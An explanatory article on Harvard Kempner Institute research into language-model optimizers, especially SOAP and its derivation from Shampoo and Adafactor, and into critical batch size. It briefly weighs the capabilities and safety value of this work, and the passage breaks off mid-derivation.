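# Harvard research on optimizers, critical batch size and hyperparameter transfer: what it adds to AI capabilities and to safety

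## What does an optimizer do, and who studies this at Harvard?

An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's weights during training. Training a large language model involves applying this rule thousands of times, often hundreds of thousands, with a small change to every weight each time. Researchers at Harvard University's Kempner Institute study which rule works best, how much data to process before each change, and how to carry settings over from small models to large ones. They have produced mathematical theory, as well as tools that shorten training, including the optimizer SOAP.

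### From text to a change of weights

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The models in the Harvard papers have between 85 million and about 2 billion parameters. Given some text, a model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large collection of documents.

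The loss measures how poor a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. In *SOAP*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained a 360-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.842, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 17 for the right token.

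The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, each measuring how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. To lower the loss, an optimizer moves the weights in the opposite direction. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Too high a learning rate makes the weights overshoot, and too low a rate wastes steps. Developers usually raise the rate from near zero at the start of training, then lower it over the rest of the run, often along a cosine curve.

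Calculating the gradient over all the text before every step would take far too much compute, so each step uses only a sample, called the batch. The batch size is the amount of data in it, usually counted in tokens. A gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so using four times the data halves the typical error. Momentum also reduces the noise by having the optimizer step along a running average of recent gradients, in which random errors partly cancel while a consistent direction remains.

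### AdamW

Most of the Harvard experiments use AdamW as the standard of comparison. Its parent, Adam, combines momentum with a separate rescaling of each weight's update. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, changed one part of Adam and added the W. In the form now common, with $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ for the weights, the update is:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

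$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad\qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

All operations apply to each weight separately. The momentum $m_t$ is a running average of gradients, which covers roughly the last ten steps with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Similarly, $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, and its square root gives the typical size of the gradient for that weight. Both averages start at zero and would be too small early on, so the versions with hats correct for this. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.03%.

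Suppose that one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. Under SGD, the first would move a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW divides the momentum $\hat m_t$ by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, which gives 1 for both weights, so both move by the full learning rate. If a weight's gradient instead flips between 1 and −1 at every step, its momentum settles at about a twentieth of the gradient's size, and the weight hardly moves.

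Common implementations of Adam had added the decay term, which pulls weights towards zero, to the gradient. The optimizer then divided the decay by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with everything else, so weights with large gradients decayed less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter fixed this by keeping the decay outside the division. On image classification, they measured a 15% relative improvement in test error, and they found that the best learning rate and the best decay depended much less on each other, so people could tune them nearly independently. AdamW has since become the default in many software frameworks, according to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). There is less agreement on how strong the decay should be. The textbook gives 0.01 as the usual value, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for language models, and several of the Harvard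 experiments use no decay.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is a simple case of preconditioning. A preconditioner is a matrix that rescales or rotates the gradient before the optimizer applies it. AdamW's matrix is diagonal, so it holds one scale factor per weight and no information about how weights interact. A full matrix would need a row and a column for every weight, or a trillion entries for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Matrix-based optimizers such as SOAP are a compromise between the two, because they treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a long list.

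The learning rate, the batch size, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\lambda$ are hyperparameters, settings that people choose rather than values learned during training. A model's width (the size of its layers) and depth (the number of layers) are also hyperparameters. Researchers usually find good values by trying many combinations. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't be lazy* that this search is too expensive for large models, which leaves developers with poor settings and wasted computation. They work on hyperparameter transfer, which uses scaling rules to keep settings tuned on a small model near-optimal on a larger one.

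### Data, compute and serial time

A better optimizer or batch size can save data, compute or serial time. Data is the number of tokens the model trains on. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, commonly estimated at six per parameter per token. Serial time is the number of updates that must happen one after another. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so extra chips can speed up a single update but cannot run successive updates at the same time.

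One of the small Harvard runs illustrates how training time can fall while data and compute stay the same. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. This is close to 20 tokens per parameter, a reference budget that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal, after a model from a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data. Each batch held 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, so the run took about 12,600 updates and 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. If the model still reached the same loss after 3.3 billion tokens with batches twice as large, the run would need only about 6,300 updates, and with twice as many chips it would finish in about half the time.

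This works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps proportionally. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, set the threshold at the point where a run needs 20% more steps than it would under proportional scaling. Past that point, finishing sooner requires more tokens and more compute. A team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei had already measured critical batch sizes for a range of tasks in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) and linked them to the noise in the gradient.

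A method can therefore save a great deal of one resource and none of another, so a "speed-up" is unclear unless it specifies steps, tokens, compute or clock time. In *Seesaw*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) enlarged the batch in stages during training where a standard schedule would only have lowered the learning rate. Their runs used as much data and compute as the standard schedule but about 36% less serial time, and the loss hardly changed. A 600-million-parameter model ended at 2.713 either way. With SOAP, at a fixed batch of 2 million tokens, Vyas and colleagues needed over 40% fewer steps than with AdamW, and so over 40% fewer tokens. Clock time fell by a little less, over 35%, because each SOAP step involves more arithmetic.

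Serial time matters most to the developers of the largest models. Meterez and colleagues write that state-of-the-art training runs take several months, and a company cannot shorten a run by adding chips once its batches have reached the critical size.

### The Kempner Institute

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence opened in 2021. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, announced a $500 million gift from Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, which Harvard Magazine described as a 15-year investment in *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute*. Zuckerberg heads Meta, which trains large language models, but the money came through the couple's philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The institute is named after Zuckerberg's mother, Karen Kempner Zuckerberg, and her parents.

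The Kempner Institute's stated aim is to understand the basis of intelligence in natural and artificial systems, on the premise that the study of brains and the study of machines can inform each other. Its *About the Kempner* also describes using the findings to develop new technologies, and research on machine learning "with an emphasis on improved performance, accuracy, and reliability". Its two faculty directors are the neurobiologist Bernardo Sabatini and Sham Kakade, who works on the mathematics of machine learning and came to Harvard from the University of Washington in 2022. Pretraining is one of many subjects studied there. The institute's *Research Roundup* (2026) for February also lists work on the sense of smell, medical AI and a smartphone method for estimating how much energy a person burns.

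The Kempner Institute has unusual computing power for a university. It began in 2023 with 144 graphics processors, the chips on which nearly all AI training runs, and in March 2026 *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) announced an expansion to 1,144. One project can now reserve nearly 400 of the strongest without stopping everyone else's work. The institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* gives the theoretical peak as 1.8 exaFLOPS, or 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. No real run reaches that peak, but at that rate the whole cluster would finish the arithmetic of the 150-million-parameter run above in under two seconds. Small runs can therefore be repeated many times with different settings, and the Harvard papers depend on this. Large runs are harder to repeat, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledged that recent language models were two orders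 of magnitude bigger than the ones on which they tested SOAP.

The work falls into two lines. Kakade's group studies optimization, meaning how the update rule, batch size and learning rate affect the course of training. Kakade summarized this work in an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Cengiz Pehlevan, an associate faculty member of the institute, leads the work on how the best settings change as a model grows wider and deeper. Pehlevan told Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, that Kakade's line explains how the best settings arise from the dynamics of training, that his own shows how to transfer them between models of different sizes, and that "you want both." Kakade and Pehlevan are both co-authors on *Anytime Pretraining*.

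Public money supports both lines of research. The optimization papers acknowledge funding from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), as well as the Chan Zuckerberg gift and a fellowship from the private Simons Foundation. Pehlevan has grants from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, and support from a Simons collaboration and a Harvard fund.

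Some of the co-authors work in industry. Udaya Ghai and Dean Foster, who worked with the Harvard researchers on the critical batch size paper, gave Amazon as their affiliation. Ghai's research there concerns supply chains, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Mastering Efficiency in AI Training*. The work on model dimensions has closer ties to industry. *Don't be lazy* has nine authors, four of whom were at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, and all of its experiments ran on Cerebras machines.

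### Speed and explanation

The same theory can make training faster and make it easier to understand. Kakade described the institute's recent results to Lang as theory "that can actually change how people train models". In the same article, Alex Damian, a collaborator now at MIT, stressed that researchers can learn from the theory what to measure in a real training run. He connected those measurements with the stability of training and the origin of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which loss falls as models and data grow. The institute's categories do not separate the two uses. Its February 2026 roundup puts *Anytime Pretraining* under "AI innovation" rather than "Interpretability and AI theory", but the innovation heading also covers a note on the physics of spin models.

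Faster training can bring powerful AI systems sooner, and a better understanding of training might help make them safe, so the balance between the two matters to people concerned with AI safety. The Harvard work is a good test of whether a better theory of deep learning mainly speeds AI up or mainly makes it better understood. A research result's capabilities contribution is the part of it that lets developers build more capable AI sooner or more cheaply. Seesaw makes such a contribution wherever a developer adopts its schedule, because it reduces the serial time of training. An explanation of why the critical batch size grows can also contribute, since a developer can use it to decide how many chips to put on a run.

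## How does SOAP work, and what theory led to it?

SOAP applies AdamW's update in rotated coordinates. For each layer, it uses the correlations between recent gradients to choose a new set of axes, expresses the gradient along those axes, rescales it as AdamW would, and rotates the result back. The axes come from an older optimizer, Shampoo, and SOAP stands for "ShampoO with Adam in the Preconditioner's eigenbasis". Harvard researchers developed SOAP in 2024, after their own experiments suggested that the optimizers most similar to AdamW would bring little further improvement.

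### Why look beyond diagonal preconditioners?

In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared five optimizers on language models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Besides SGD and Adam, they tested Adafactor, which saves memory by storing less than Adam; Signum, which uses only the sign of each weight's momentum and so moves every weight by the same amount; and Lion, a close variant of Signum found by an automated search over algorithms. For each optimizer, they tried learning rates spaced by a factor of √10, then varied the other settings one at a time.

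SGD did worst. The other four reached nearly the same loss, and a badly chosen learning rate hurt them about equally. A sixth optimizer, Sophia, did no better than Signum in a separate test.

The researchers also tested which weights benefit from adaptive scaling. They trained most of the weight matrices with plain SGD and kept adaptive scaling only for the last layer, which produces a score for each possible next token, and the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals inside the network. The results came close to Adam's. The matrices trained with SGD hold most of a model's parameters, so most of the model seems to benefit little from Adam's separate scaling factor for each weight.

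Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum all adjust each weight's update separately, which makes them diagonal preconditioning methods. Zhao and colleagues concluded that switching among such methods was unlikely to improve performance, and that progress would probably require non-diagonal ones. Their evidence comes from a single dataset and mostly from one batch size, about 131,000 tokens, so the four may not perform equally well at much larger batches. All five authors later co-wrote the SOAP paper.

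### AdaGrad's matrix

The natural place to look for a non-diagonal method is AdaGrad, an optimizer from 2011 of which Adam is a simplified descendant. Take a layer whose weights form a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and write its gradient as one long list $g_t$ of $mn$ numbers. Full-matrix AdaGrad accumulates the products of all pairs of entries and uses the result as a preconditioner:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + g_t g_t^\top \qquad\qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,H_t^{-1/2} g_t$$

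Each diagonal entry of $H$ is the sum of one weight's squared gradients. Adam keeps only the diagonal and replaces the sum with a running average. The other entries measure how the gradients of two different weights vary together.

A case with two weights illustrates what the extra entries contribute. Suppose that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A diagonal method would divide both gradients by √5, or about 2.24, and so treat the weights alike. But the large off-diagonal entries mean that the two gradients usually have the same sign. The matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. The stretch factor, or eigenvalue, is 9 along the direction in which both weights grow together and 1 along the direction in which one grows as the other shrinks. Multiplying by $H^{-1/2}$ rotates the gradient onto these directions, divides each coordinate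 by the square root of its eigenvalue (3 and 1), and rotates it back. AdaGrad therefore takes relatively larger steps in the direction where gradients have been small, even though that direction does not line up with any single weight.

This takes too much memory and compute for real networks. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, so its $H$ has 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> entries and would fill 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations per update grows as $m^3n^3$, which is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> for this layer. A single update of this layer would therefore take more than a thousand times the compute of the entire 150-million-parameter training run described earlier.

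### Shampoo's two small matrices

Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced Shampoo in 2018 as an affordable approximation. It leaves the gradient as an $m$ by $n$ matrix $G$ and accumulates two much smaller matrices:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_t G_t^\top \qquad\qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t$$

With the current values of all three matrices, each step changes the layer's weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

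$L$ is $m$ by $m$ and records how the rows of the gradient vary together, and $R$ is $n$ by $n$ and does the same for the columns. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, $L$ and $R$ together hold 34 million numbers, while $H$ holds about 8 million times as many.

Shampoo approximates $H$ from $L$ and $R$ with a Kronecker product, written $\otimes$. In the product $A \otimes B$, the entry for two weights is the entry of $A$ for their rows times the entry of $B$ for their columns. Gupta, Koren and Singer proved that $L^{1/2} \otimes R^{1/2}$ is an upper bound on $H$, up to a constant factor, and used it in place of $H$. AdaGrad takes the inverse square root of $H$, so the exponents of 1/2 in this substitute become −1/4.

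Shampoo was still hard to run at scale. Anil, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning*, found that calculating the inverse roots could take 100 times as long as the rest of a training step. The team, mostly at Google, moved this work to ordinary processors alongside the AI chips and recomputed the roots only once every few hundred steps. Their Shampoo trained an English-to-French translation model in half as many steps as a well-tuned Adam and in 45% less clock time. On the language model BERT, it took 16% fewer steps than the best existing optimizer, but only 4% less clock time. They also found that exponents other than 1/4 sometimes worked better, and used 1/2 in some experiments.

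### Why the exponent should be 1/2

Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, gave a theoretical reason for the larger exponent. They looked for the Kronecker product closest to $H$, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. Mathematicians had already shown how to find it. A certain rearrangement of entries turns any Kronecker product into a rank-one matrix (a column multiplied by a row), so the best Kronecker approximation of $H$ corresponds to the best rank-one approximation of the rearranged $H$.

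A standard way to find a best rank-one approximation is power iteration. One starts with a guess and multiplies it by the matrix again and again, so that the strongest component grows faster than the rest and takes over. The Harvard team worked out what one round means for gradients, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G\,R_{\text{old}}\,G^\top] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G^\top L_{\text{old}}\,G\,]$$

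If both guesses start as the identity matrix, one round gives $L = \mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ and $R = \mathbb{E}[G^\top G]$. Shampoo already keeps these matrices, but as sums rather than averages. The resulting approximation, $H \approx L \otimes R$, is the square of the original algorithm's $L^{1/2} \otimes R^{1/2}$. Putting $L \otimes R$ into AdaGrad's update gives $L^{-1/2}\,G\,R^{-1/2}$, with exponents of $-1/2$ instead of the original $-1/4$.

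One round would not be enough from an arbitrary starting point, but the identity works well because it tends to overlap most with the leading component of the rearranged matrix. Its overlap with each component is the sum of that component's eigenvalues. The leading component has no negative eigenvalues, so they add up, while the others generally have eigenvalues of both signs, which partly cancel.

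The scale of $L \otimes R$ still needs correcting. If every gradient doubles, $H$ grows fourfold, but $L \otimes R$ grows sixteenfold because $L$ and $R$ each grow fourfold. Dividing $L \otimes R$ by the trace of $L$, the sum of its diagonal entries, corrects the scale and makes the formula exact whenever $H$ is a Kronecker product.

In experiments on a digit classifier and two image-recognition networks (a ResNet and a ConvNeXt), one round came very close to the best possible Kronecker product, while the original Shampoo formula fit much worse. The agreement was weaker in some layers of a vision transformer, where even the best Kronecker product matched $H$ less well. None of the tests used a language model.

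The same analysis covers curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes curvature in full. Its Gauss-Newton part leaves out the term that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs, and can replace $H$ in the derivation above for a language model's usual loss. Morwani and colleagues found that the approximation to this part got worse when they calculated $L$ and $R$ as people do in practice, using the correct answers and gradients averaged over a batch (256 examples in their test). The evidence that Shampoo tracks true curvature is therefore weaker at large batches, where SOAP later did best.

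The result did not by itself make any optimizer faster, because people who use Shampoo already tune the exponent and could reach 1/2 by trial and error. Morwani and colleagues acknowledged this and described the benefit as "a significant difference in our understanding of how Shampoo works". The corrected formula also has a property that the original lacks, and that property led to SOAP.

### Shampoo is Adafactor in rotated coordinates

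Vyas and colleagues proved that Shampoo with exponent 1/2 and the trace correction is the same algorithm as Adafactor run in the basis of the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$. Adafactor is a version of Adam that saves memory by storing row and column totals of the average squared gradients instead of a value for every weight. It estimates each weight's value as its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. Statisticians use the same formula for the expected counts in a two-way table whose rows and columns are independent.

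The proof takes an idealized setting in which $L$ and $R$ are averages over the whole dataset. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the eigenvectors of $L$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, and let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be those of $R$, with eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. All have length one. Stack them as the columns of two matrices, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$. The rotated gradient and its entries are then

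$$G' = Q_L^\top\,G\,Q_R \qquad\qquad G'_{ij} = u_i^\top G\,v_j$$

In these coordinates Shampoo's update is simple. Multiplying by $L^{-1/2}$ divides row $i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ divides column $j$ by $\sqrt{\mu_j}$. With the trace correction (the trace of $L$ equals the sum of its eigenvalues), Shampoo multiplies each entry $G'_{ij}$ by

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,\mu_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}\right)^{-1/2}$$

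Now run Adafactor on $G'$. Let $A_i$ be the total of the average squared entries in row $i$ and $C_j$ the total for column $j$. By Adafactor's rule, the factor for entry $G'_{ij}$ is

$$\left(\frac{A_i\,C_j}{\sum_k A_k}\right)^{-1/2}$$

It remains to check that the row totals equal the $\lambda_i$ and the column totals equal the $\mu_j$. For a row,

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\sum_j (u_i^\top G\,v_j)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_i^\top G\rVert^2 = u_i^\top\,\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]\,u_i = u_i^\top L\,u_i = \lambda_i$$

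The second equality holds because the $v_j$ form a complete set of perpendicular axes, and the squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates along such axes. The last equality follows from the definition of an eigenvector. The same argument with rows and columns swapped gives $C_j = \mu_j$, so the two sets of factors are identical.

As an example, take a layer of two by two weights in which $L$ and $R$ both have eigenvalues 4 and 1. The trace is 5. The estimated average squares for the four rotated coordinates are 16/5, 4/5, 4/5 and 1/5, and the factors are their inverse square roots:

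| | μ = 4 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 4 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| λ = 1 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

The coordinate with the largest typical gradient shrinks by almost half, and the one with the smallest more than doubles. If the estimates are right, all four coordinates end up with a typical size of 1.

But the estimates may be wrong. True average squares of 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would have the same row and column totals, so Shampoo would apply the same four factors as before. Adam tracks the average square of each coordinate separately, so it would multiply the first coordinate by 0.53 and each of the others by 1.41. This suggests replacing Adafactor with Adam in the rotated coordinates, which is what SOAP does.

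### The algorithm

For each layer, SOAP keeps the running averages $L$ and $R$, their approximate eigenvectors $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, the momentum $M$, and the average $V$ of the squared rotated gradient. One training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the layer's gradient $G$ on the current batch.
2. Rotate it: $G' = Q_L^\top\,G\,Q_R$.
3. Update the momentum, $M \leftarrow \beta_1 M + (1-\beta_1)\,G$, and rotate a copy of it: $M' = Q_L^\top\,M\,Q_R$.
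4. Update the average squares, entry by entry: $V \leftarrow \beta_2 V + (1-\beta_2)\,(G')^2$.
5. Divide, entry by entry: $N' = M' / \sqrt{V + \epsilon}$.
6. Rotate back, $N = Q_L\,N'\,Q_R^\top$, and change the weights: $W \leftarrow W - \eta N$.
7. Update the correlation matrices: $L \leftarrow \beta_2 L + (1-\beta_2)\,GG^\top$ and $R \leftarrow \beta_2 R + (1-\beta_2)\,G^\top G$.
8. Once every $f$ steps, refresh the axes: $Q_L \leftarrow \mathrm{QR}(L\,Q_L)$ and $Q_R \leftarrow \mathrm{QR}(R\,Q_R)$.

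Bias correction and weight decay work as in AdamW. SOAP refreshes the axes with another single round of power iteration. It multiplies the old axes by $L$, which moves them towards the current eigenvectors of $L$, then uses QR decomposition, a standard matrix routine, to make them perpendicular and of length one again. This is faster than computing eigenvectors from scratch, which SOAP does only once, at the start.

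Computing eigenvectors takes a lot of compute, so SOAP refreshes them only occasionally, for instance every ten steps, but it updates its average of the squared gradients at every step because that takes little compute. In Shampoo, the directions and the scale factors both come from the same stored inverse roots, so both become outdated between refreshes. SOAP also keeps its momentum in the original coordinates, so old momentum stays valid when the axes change.

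SOAP uses ordinary AdamW for parameters that form a list instead of a matrix, such as those of LayerNorm. The first and last layers of a language model have one dimension as large as the vocabulary. A correlation matrix for that dimension would be too big, so SOAP leaves that side unrotated. If neither side were rotated, SOAP would be Adam. SOAP has one more hyperparameter than AdamW, the refresh interval $f$, while Shampoo needs several more, including its exponents.

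### Earlier versions of the idea

Other researchers had already combined a rotation with separate scale factors. The line begins with K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, built by approximating each layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, then improved it. Their method, E-KFAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces its eigenvalues with the measured average square of the gradient along each one. (Safety researchers have since used the same approximation in influence functions, which estimate how individual training documents affect a model.)

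George and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed set of axes, the measured average squares approximate the full matrix more closely than any other scale factors. This is because rotating a matrix does not change its total squared error, the scale factors affect only the diagonal in the rotated coordinates, and the measured averages make the error there zero. SOAP's $V$ estimates the same quantities. They noted that a closer approximation does not guarantee a better step, but in their tests on small image networks, E-KFAC generally made faster progress per pass over the data than K-FAC, and it lost less when they refreshed the eigenvectors rarely. They suggested running Adam in the rotated coordinates as future work.

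The closest precedent is in an appendix to the March 2021 version of the Google paper on Shampoo. Anil and colleagues applied the E-KFAC correction to Shampoo and wrote an update that rotates the gradient, divides by the root of the accumulated squares, and rotates back. They reported that their experiments "did not show significant improvements" over standard Shampoo. They gave no data, but said they planned to explore the method further. Vyas and colleagues describe that algorithm as essentially equivalent to SOAP for matrix-shaped layers, and claim only to be the first to evaluate it systematically.

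Nobody has established why the two groups reached different conclusions. Vyas and colleagues suspect that implementation details are the cause. One difference is that the formula in the appendix sums squared gradients from the start of training, whereas SOAP uses a running average that gives older ones less and less weight. *Purifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the correction works with a plain sum.

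That paper, from researchers at Cambridge and Meta, also gives the clearest explanation of why the correction helps. Practical versions of Shampoo rely on grafting, which takes the direction of each layer's step from Shampoo and its length from Adam. The researchers hypothesized that grafting makes up for scale factors that are out of date and wrongly sized. Correcting the factors at every step, as SOAP does, should then make grafting unnecessary, and in their image-classification experiments it did. On a benchmark task of reconstructing MRI scans, the corrected Shampoo reached the target in 2,536 steps on average, against 4,301 with grafting. On a larger image task, it took 5% fewer steps but saved no clock time.

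Their experiments also bear on how up to date the axes must be. On one small vision task, computing the eigenvectors essentially once, at the start of training, and then freezing them gave a training loss of about 0.12, compared with 0.3 for AdamW. Keeping the eigenvectors accurate during the first tenth of training lowered the loss to 0.04, but doing so during the last tenth made no difference. On the same task, SOAP's default refresh ended at a worse loss than full eigenvector calculations and was slightly slower than a scheme that ran them only when needed. Vyas and colleagues had found the default refresh just as good as full calculations on language models.

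A method nearly identical to SOAP had been described about three years before anyone published a systematic test of it. The Harvard group contributed the proof that connects Shampoo to Adafactor, a simple working implementation, and careful tests on language models. The theory mattered because it gave them reason to expect the method to work after an earlier attempt had failed, though the algorithm could have been found without it.

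### Memory and arithmetic

SOAP needs more memory than AdamW. Besides the weights themselves and the network's intermediate results, a layer of $m$ by $n$ weights requires storage for

$$2m^2 + 2n^2 + 3mn$$

numbers. The first term covers $L$ and $Q_L$, the second $R$ and $Q_R$, and the third the gradient, $M$ and $V$. AdamW needs only the $3mn$. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, every one of these matrices has the same size, so SOAP stores 7 units against AdamW's 3. At four bytes per number, that is about 470 megabytes against 200. The ratio is worse for oblong layers. A layer four times as wide as it is tall, common in transformers, needs 3.8 times as much as under AdamW.

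Vyas and colleagues tested two ways to reduce SOAP's memory use. Using Adafactor instead of Adam in the rotated coordinates avoids storing one matrix the size of the layer and barely affects the loss. Rotating only the shorter side of each layer saves more memory but hurts performance more, though the result was still as good as Shampoo or slightly better. With both changes, SOAP uses less memory than AdamW across a whole standard transformer and still reached a lower loss.

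SOAP does extra matrix multiplications at every step, to rotate gradients and to update $L$ and $R$, and it refreshes the axes every $f$ steps. This extra work doesn't depend on the batch size, but the work of computing the gradient grows with it, so the overhead is a smaller share of each step when the batch is large. In these experiments, SOAP's multiplications ran at 32-bit precision, which is slower than the 16-bit arithmetic typical of the rest of training, so there was some room to speed them up.

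### The original experiments

Vyas and colleagues compared SOAP with AdamW and with a distributed version of Shampoo that Meta researchers wrote. They trained models of 360 and 660 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, for about 20 tokens per parameter. With batches of 2 million tokens, the smaller model took 3,200 steps and the larger took 6,400.

Researchers can easily bias a comparison of optimizers by tuning their own method more carefully than its rivals. Here, the researchers tuned the rivals more. At the 2-million-token batch size, they tuned only the learning rate for SOAP. For AdamW they also tried different values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on the 360-million-parameter model, and for Shampoo they varied the exponents and two other settings. The extra tuning barely improved the results.

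To measure how many steps SOAP saves over AdamW, the researchers trained SOAP on 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of the data, each time with a full learning-rate schedule. They fitted a curve to the final losses and used it to calculate how much training SOAP needed to match AdamW. Finding the step at which a single long SOAP run reached AdamW's final loss would have understated the saving. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve that ends with the run, so the loss halfway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to be half as long.

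| Batch size | Compared with | Fewer steps | Less clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | AdamW | at least 40% | at least 35% |
| 2 million tokens | Shampoo | about 20% | about 20% |
| 256,000 tokens | AdamW | about 25% | at least 15% |
| 256,000 tokens | Shampoo | about 10% | about 10% |

The figures for the smaller batch come only from the 360-million-parameter model. The savings in steps and time imply that a SOAP step took roughly 8% longer than an AdamW step at the large batch size and 13% longer at the small one. The researchers measured speed on a single H100 chip and did not test dividing the optimizer's work among many chips, which a developer could do. SOAP also kept its advantage over AdamW in a run five times as long, with about 100 tokens per parameter. Later tests by other groups, on larger models and against newer optimizers such as Muon, are a better guide to what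 a developer should expect.

To test the idea behind the design, the researchers refreshed the axes at intervals ranging from every step to every 100 steps, retuning the learning rate for each interval. With a refresh at every step, SOAP and Shampoo performed almost equally well, as the equivalence proof implies, given that Adam and Adafactor differ so little in the rotated coordinates. As refreshes became rarer, both optimizers got worse, but SOAP declined much more slowly, presumably because it keeps its scale factors up to date. Both beat AdamW at every interval.

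SOAP's lead over AdamW was larger with large batches. To examine this, the researchers trained the 360-million-parameter model with AdamW at 256,000 tokens per batch and took its final loss as a target. They then enlarged the batch and counted the steps each optimizer needed to reach that loss. Under proportional scaling, doubling the batch would halve the steps. AdamW fell well short of this as batches grew, while SOAP stayed much closer to it, so SOAP has the higher critical batch size. The researchers did not give a figure for either optimizer's critical batch size.

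Part of the 40% saving therefore reflects how poorly AdamW uses batches of 2 million tokens on models this small. The saving should be closer to 25% for a developer who trains such a model with smaller batches, and could be larger for one who uses many chips at once to finish quickly. Earlier studies of optimizers that use curvature had found the same dependence on batch size.

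## How large can a batch be before training wastes data?

SOAP has a higher critical batch size than AdamW, but every optimizer has one. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI attributed this limit to noise in the gradient. Adding examples to a small batch reduces that noise, which makes each step more useful. Once little noise remains, further examples barely change the step, so almost all the compute spent on them is wasted.

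### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* derives the turning point from the effect of a single SGD step. Let $g$ be the true gradient over all the data, $H$ the Hessian, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix that describes how gradients from single examples scatter around $g$. After a step with learning rate $\eta$ and a batch of $B$ examples, the expected loss is approximately

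$$L - \eta\,|g|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(g^\top H g + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The second term is the gain from moving downhill, and the last is the penalty for overshooting. Part of the penalty comes from curvature along the gradient and part from noise, and only the noise part shrinks as the batch grows. With the best learning rate for each batch size, one step lowers the loss by

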